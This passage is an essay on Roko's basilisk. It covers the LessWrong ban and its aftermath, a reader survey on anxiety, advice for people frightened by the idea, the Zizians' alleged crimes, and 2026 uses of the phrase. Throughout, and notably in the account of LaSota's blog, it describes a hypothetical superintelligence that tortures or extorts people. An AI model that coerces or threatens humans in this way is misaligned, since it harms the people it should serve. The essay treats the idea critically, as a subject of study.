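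*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes part of a longer explanation that Yudkowsky later gave on Reddit. He was shocked that someone could believe he had invented an idea that would make future AIs torture people, and then promptly post it on the public internet. He thought Roko's version was wrong but close to a large class of possible information hazards, none of which could do a reader any good. Since there was no benefit to weigh against the harm, he thought it didn't matter how likely the harm was. He pointed out that in "BLIT", the story that gave the basilisk its name, the villains are the people who paint the deadly image on walls.

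The two explanations are compatible, but they leave different impressions. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote as though an AI could really harm a careless reader, so anyone who saw only that reply could fairly conclude that he took the threat seriously. His later argument also assumes that deleting the post had no downside, in which case even a tiny chance of harm would be enough to justify it. But the deletion turned out to have a significant downside.

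### What the ban did

The ban lasted more than five years. Moderators removed strings of comments, and people who wanted to discuss the subject wrote about it cryptically. Roko deleted everything he had posted on the site and left, returning only briefly some months later.

RationalWiki reports that one user tried to end the censorship by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator censored a post, hoping to provoke a harmful regulation that would make the end of the world very slightly more likely. People on LessWrong took the threat seriously. Although it was an ordinary threat from a real person, Yudkowsky handled it as he recommended handling the basilisk's, by refusing to give in.

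A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote about the argument on RationalWiki and inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that people on LessWrong believed it. RationalWiki was the main source on the story for several years. Most of the people who could have corrected its account were on LessWrong, where they were not allowed to discuss the argument. Bensinger, who worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, blames LessWrong's moderation for much of the mythology that followed. He describes later writers trying to make sense of "a stew of rumors and partly-understood forum logs".

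The name "Roko's basilisk" began to trend on Google only in late 2012. By mid-2014, people with no connection to LessWrong were sharing the story for entertainment. In *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a June 2014 thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, one user thought the story sounded like a Greg Egan science fiction novel, and that people on LessWrong seemed to think they were living in one. Another accused them of claiming to respect rationality while worshipping their own leaders, scriptures and machine gods.

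A month later, David Auerbach wrote about it in Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He described LessWrong users as "freaked out" and quoted a friend who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism". Bensinger objected that Auerbach had not addressed how many LessWrong users, if any, believed in the basilisk. According to Bensinger, other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument, both as a reason to oppose AI safety work and as a reason to support it.

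RationalWiki gives a different account of the first reactions, describing commenters who complained that reading the post had made the AI more likely to punish them. Both accounts could be true, since a few commenters may have been frightened and many unconvinced. The main evidence that LessWrong as a whole believed the argument was the ban, but Yudkowsky's reasons for the ban did not require him to believe the argument.

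In 2015 Bensinger announced that the ban had ended. He invited readers to send people to LessWrong's new encyclopedia page on the subject, though moderators could still delete low-quality discussions. Yudkowsky has since called removing the post "a huge mistake". He publicly expressed regret in 2015 for overreacting, according to Wikipedia's article on the basilisk.

### Whether secrecy could have worked

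Bensinger thinks the ban was a mistake whether or not the idea was dangerous. In his view, if someone might have repaired Roko's argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko on a public thread. If nobody could have repaired it, continuing to ban the topic was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

What happened is usually called the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information makes more people look for it. A commenter under Bensinger's post concluded that censorship on the internet seldom works, and that developing a defence against a dangerous idea is usually better than hiding it. Another replied that nobody hears about the censorship that succeeds, and gave the example of a bot that removed every post about Tesla from Reddit's technology forum for over a year before anyone noticed.

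He is right that famous failures are a biased sample, so the basilisk can't show that suppression usually fails. It does suggest that loud suppression is worse than quiet suppression. Someone else in the thread observed that experts rarely hide dangerous knowledge. They put it on page 425 of the third volume of a textbook, which almost no one who might misuse it will reach. Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", similarly advised that the best response is often to carry on as though no hazard existed.

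Yudkowsky's general rule went further than deleting the original post. He wrote in 2014 that experts on an information hazard should never discuss it, even to explain why a particular version fails, because somebody might see how to repair that version. The rule makes sense while the idea is secret, but once the idea is public, the rule mostly harms people who have already heard it. In 2013 a frightened reader could find the threat in several places but could not openly ask about it on LessWrong, where people best understood the decision theory behind it.

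The rule also kept critics from seeing the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side, the objections that LessWrong users had made in 2010. Refusing to discuss the argument made the community look as if it had no answer to it. Mitchell Porter, a user quoted by RationalWiki, wrote that the topic became a legend because people had hurriedly hidden it when they could have discussed whether the threat made sense.

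### How many people it frightened

The best figures come from LessWrong's 2016 survey of its readers, which asked whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk.

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 142 | 9% |
| Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 189 | 12% |
| No | 1,275 | 79% |

About one in five respondents had felt some anxiety, and more than half of those blamed their general tendency to worry. Because respondents chose to take part, these shares may not hold for all readers. They may be too low if people who were badly upset by the idea had stopped visiting the site, or too high if people with a story to tell about the basilisk were keener to answer. The question also did not distinguish a moment's unease from months of distress.

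According to The Nation (2025), the basilisk is still "a traumatizing thought experiment" for many Rationalists. This could be true of some of the 142, but four-fifths of respondents had felt no anxiety about it.

There are few descriptions of the people who were badly affected. A commenter under Bensinger's post, who seems to have known of the person most upset in 2010, remembered someone with very strong emotions who was prone to both anxiety and obsession. According to RationalWiki, some people have suffered serious distress over ideas like the basilisk even though they were fairly sure the problem was silly.

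In May 2023, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that a new user worried about the basilisk or something similar still turned up "once a month or so". This estimate includes only people who posted about their fears on LessWrong.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody had "actually been bitten" by the basilisk, meaning that no one had given a future AI a reason to hurt them. Some people had still suffered from their fear of it.

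### A secular community and a religious argument

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the affair in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's* (2018). She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own intentions as a case of implicit religion, a scholarly term for commitments that work like a religion for people who would not call themselves religious. She examines both the argument's religious ancestry and the community's reaction to it. Her sources include Reddit threads from 2015 in which users proposed their own ways to defeat the basilisk.

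She is most interested in a tension within the community. LessWrong's users aimed to perfect human rationality and looked down on religion, yet the episode involved an all-powerful judge, punishment after death and knowledge that was dangerous to have. RationalWiki makes the same comparison less politely, advising readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

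Bensinger suspects that Roko's objection to building a certain AI came to be understood as a demand to serve it partly because people are tempted to equate a strange idea with the most similar religious one. The original post fits the religious pattern less well than the common version does, because few religious arguments conclude that people should prevent their god from existing.

Singler's comparison helps explain why the story is so easy to remember and why it frightens people who have no interest in decision theory. It has no bearing on whether the argument's premises are true. An argument can resemble a sermon about hell and still be sound, so anyone who rejects the basilisk needs another reason.

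### Advice for people who are afraid

When worried users posted on LessWrong, others used to explain why the threat would not work, and the worried users would then ask about a special case the explanation had not covered. Raemon came to believe that no explanation would satisfy them, because each one left them wondering whether they had misunderstood it. He thinks many of them are caught in a loop in which worrying about the question encourages more worrying.

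Clinical psychologists describe a similar cycle in obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety. Reassurance brings brief relief, but the doubt comes back, and the person learns to seek reassurance again. Therapists therefore often help patients tolerate the doubt and stop checking. The research mostly concerns fears of things like contamination and illness, so it supports Raemon's impression only by analogy.

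Raemon suggests that anyone who has been distressed about the basilisk for more than a week consider why they are still thinking about it. The question might be important and deserve the attention, or it might just be interesting. It might also have started an anxious spiral that no longer has much to do with finding an answer. Or the person might already have been prone to anxiety for an unrelated reason, and the basilisk gave them something to be anxious about. He thinks the last two explanations are more likely for people in distress, though he admits that it is hard for them to tell which applies.

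He also argues against thinking further about acausal threats, because doing so makes things worse if they are dangerous and wastes time if they are not. This leaves out a possibility he lists himself, that the danger is real and something practical can be done about it. But the most plausible practical defence is to refuse, and a person can decide to refuse without learning anything more about the AI.

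His advice is mostly ordinary: sleep, decent food, time with friends and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle. He expects a therapist to help, and one commenter added that the therapist does not need to understand acausal trade. If the thoughts are intrusive and persistent, he suggests asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety. He guesses that a condition needing treatment is involved in more than 30% of cases where the fear has lasted over a month.

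He wrote a short script for people whose friends have been dismissive. They can use it to ask a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. The limit makes it easier for the friend to agree. He thinks talking face to face is more reassuring than exchanging text.

Raemon calls all of these "first guesses" because he had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. The post had a mixed reception. Its score was low enough at first that he asked why people were voting it down, and wondered whether they disliked the assumption that a worried person has an anxiety problem. A commenter argued that telling people to move on does not take the question seriously, and that the intended readers would resent it unless it came with an argument.

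Raemon thinks it at least moderately likely that AI will kill everyone this century, and that people should work through that fear until they understand it. But he acknowledged that a newcomer may find the argument about AI risk and the one about acausal threats equally bewildering, and he had no simple test for when someone has thought enough about either.

One reader who replied had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months. This person recognised the anxiety loop at once and wrote that it had "literally happened to me". The post had also recommended Andrew Critch's essay on acausal norms as a healthier direction for such thoughts, but this made the reader's anxiety worse by adding another special case to worry about. The reader thought that if agents can reason about one another without detailed simulations, then even a rough idea of an AI might be dangerous.

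### The Zizians

In 2025 the basilisk began to appear in crime reporting on a small group often called the Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as their leader. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes them as very bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and animal rights. LaSota's lawyers have told a court that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

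The best evidence about the basilisk's role is LaSota's own blog. According to Wikipedia's article, the thought experiment heavily influenced the group's philosophy, and LaSota believes the basilisk is real. In support, the article quotes a blog passage in which she recalls coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe to demoralise her.

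The threat LaSota described is nearly the reverse of Roko's. His AI punishes people who do too little to save the world, while LaSota's AIs punish someone for trying, so they are more like the rival agents that threaten anyone who complies. The passage is good evidence that she once feared acausal punishment, but weaker evidence of what her associates believed, or of what she or they believed years later.

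Other accounts are less direct. The Nation reports that Ziz considered her group the only true Rationalists, and that the group was intent on "solving" the basilisk. *The Zizians*, a hostile account by the pseudonymous Mojave, treats functional decision theory and the basilisk as parts of the group's philosophy. It opens with a 2019 protest in which masked figures in black robes occupied the venue for a reunion held by the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Futurism's *Long Hissssstory*, published soon after the arrests of early 2025, retells the basilisk story but traces the group's ideas more broadly to Yudkowsky's version of rationality.

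The Associated Press links the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and someone later killed the landlord. Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. In January 2025, a highway shootout in Vermont killed a member of the group and David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent.

Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. In a July 2026 filing, the defence argued that there were reasons to doubt the accuracy of the police accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). The court held its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September. Judge Christina Reiss was worried about how slowly the two sides were exchanging evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*).

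In June 2026 prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged the Zajkos' daughter, Michelle, with murder, burglary and conspiracy. The district attorney believes she did not act alone and has not claimed to know who fired the gun. She denies involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. She is also charged with providing the gun used to kill Maland.

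Police in Maryland arrested Michelle Zajko, LaSota and Daniel Blank in February 2025. As of June 2026, all three faced state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faced a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. By then, a judge had agreed to a defence request to evaluate her competency. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that LaSota was due to represent herself in the federal case in November.

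None of these charges depends on what anyone believed about future AIs. The Pennsylvania prosecutor described a family quarrel. Michelle Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year, and they died hours after her mother texted her hoping to reconcile.

Some LessWrong users nevertheless think that decision theory explains part of the group's behaviour. One suggested that LaSota refused to cooperate with police because she had adopted a policy of making arrests difficult, and that the same reasoning could lead someone to start a gunfight, since police who expected one would be less willing to make an arrest. This user was speculating about motive and had no special knowledge of the shootings.

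It would also be a bad application of the theory. A policy can deter only people whose behaviour depends on it, and an officer who pulls over a stranger's car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory. Always refusing to pay blackmailers also doesn't imply being willing to attack anyone. Another LessWrong user thought that people who expect these theories to recommend radically different behaviour in ordinary life have usually misunderstood them, and gave the Zizians as an example.

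A belief in acausal threats is also far too common to explain the violence by itself. Hundreds of people said in the 2016 survey that the basilisk had made them anxious, and Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and lead ordinary lives. The belief might still have mattered when combined with isolation, other convictions or loyalty to particular people. Showing that it did would require evidence of what the killers were thinking at the time, which an old blog post by LaSota cannot provide.

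### How people use the phrase in 2026

Many writers now use "Roko's basilisk" as a convenient name for other things. Evan Ratliff, who spent years reporting on the Zizians for Wired, wrote that their story had begun to seem like a basilisk itself, because anyone who examined it became trapped in its world. The passage appears in Longreads' *the delirious violent impossible true story of the zizians* (2025).

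In *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026), Albert Burneko uses Roko's basilisk to attack the AI industry. He was responding to two Anthropic engineers who had written that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. One had resigned, but Burneko complains that most people in the industry who make such predictions keep building AI and want everyone else to accept it as inevitable. He thinks the basilisk works the same way, because people who accept it treat an imagined future as settled and adjust to it in advance, when they could decide together not to allow it.

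Burneko criticises the common version of the argument, in which the wise course is to help the AI. He concludes that people can refuse to build the AI that threatens them, and Roko drew a similar conclusion in 2010.

The subject no longer causes much alarm on LessWrong. In April 2026 a user published a post called "Roko's Basilisk may work on humans". Nobody banned it, and other users voted its score down to −8. According to RationalWiki, before Roko's post the site's users had likewise usually voted down and ignored far-fetched extensions of its ideas.
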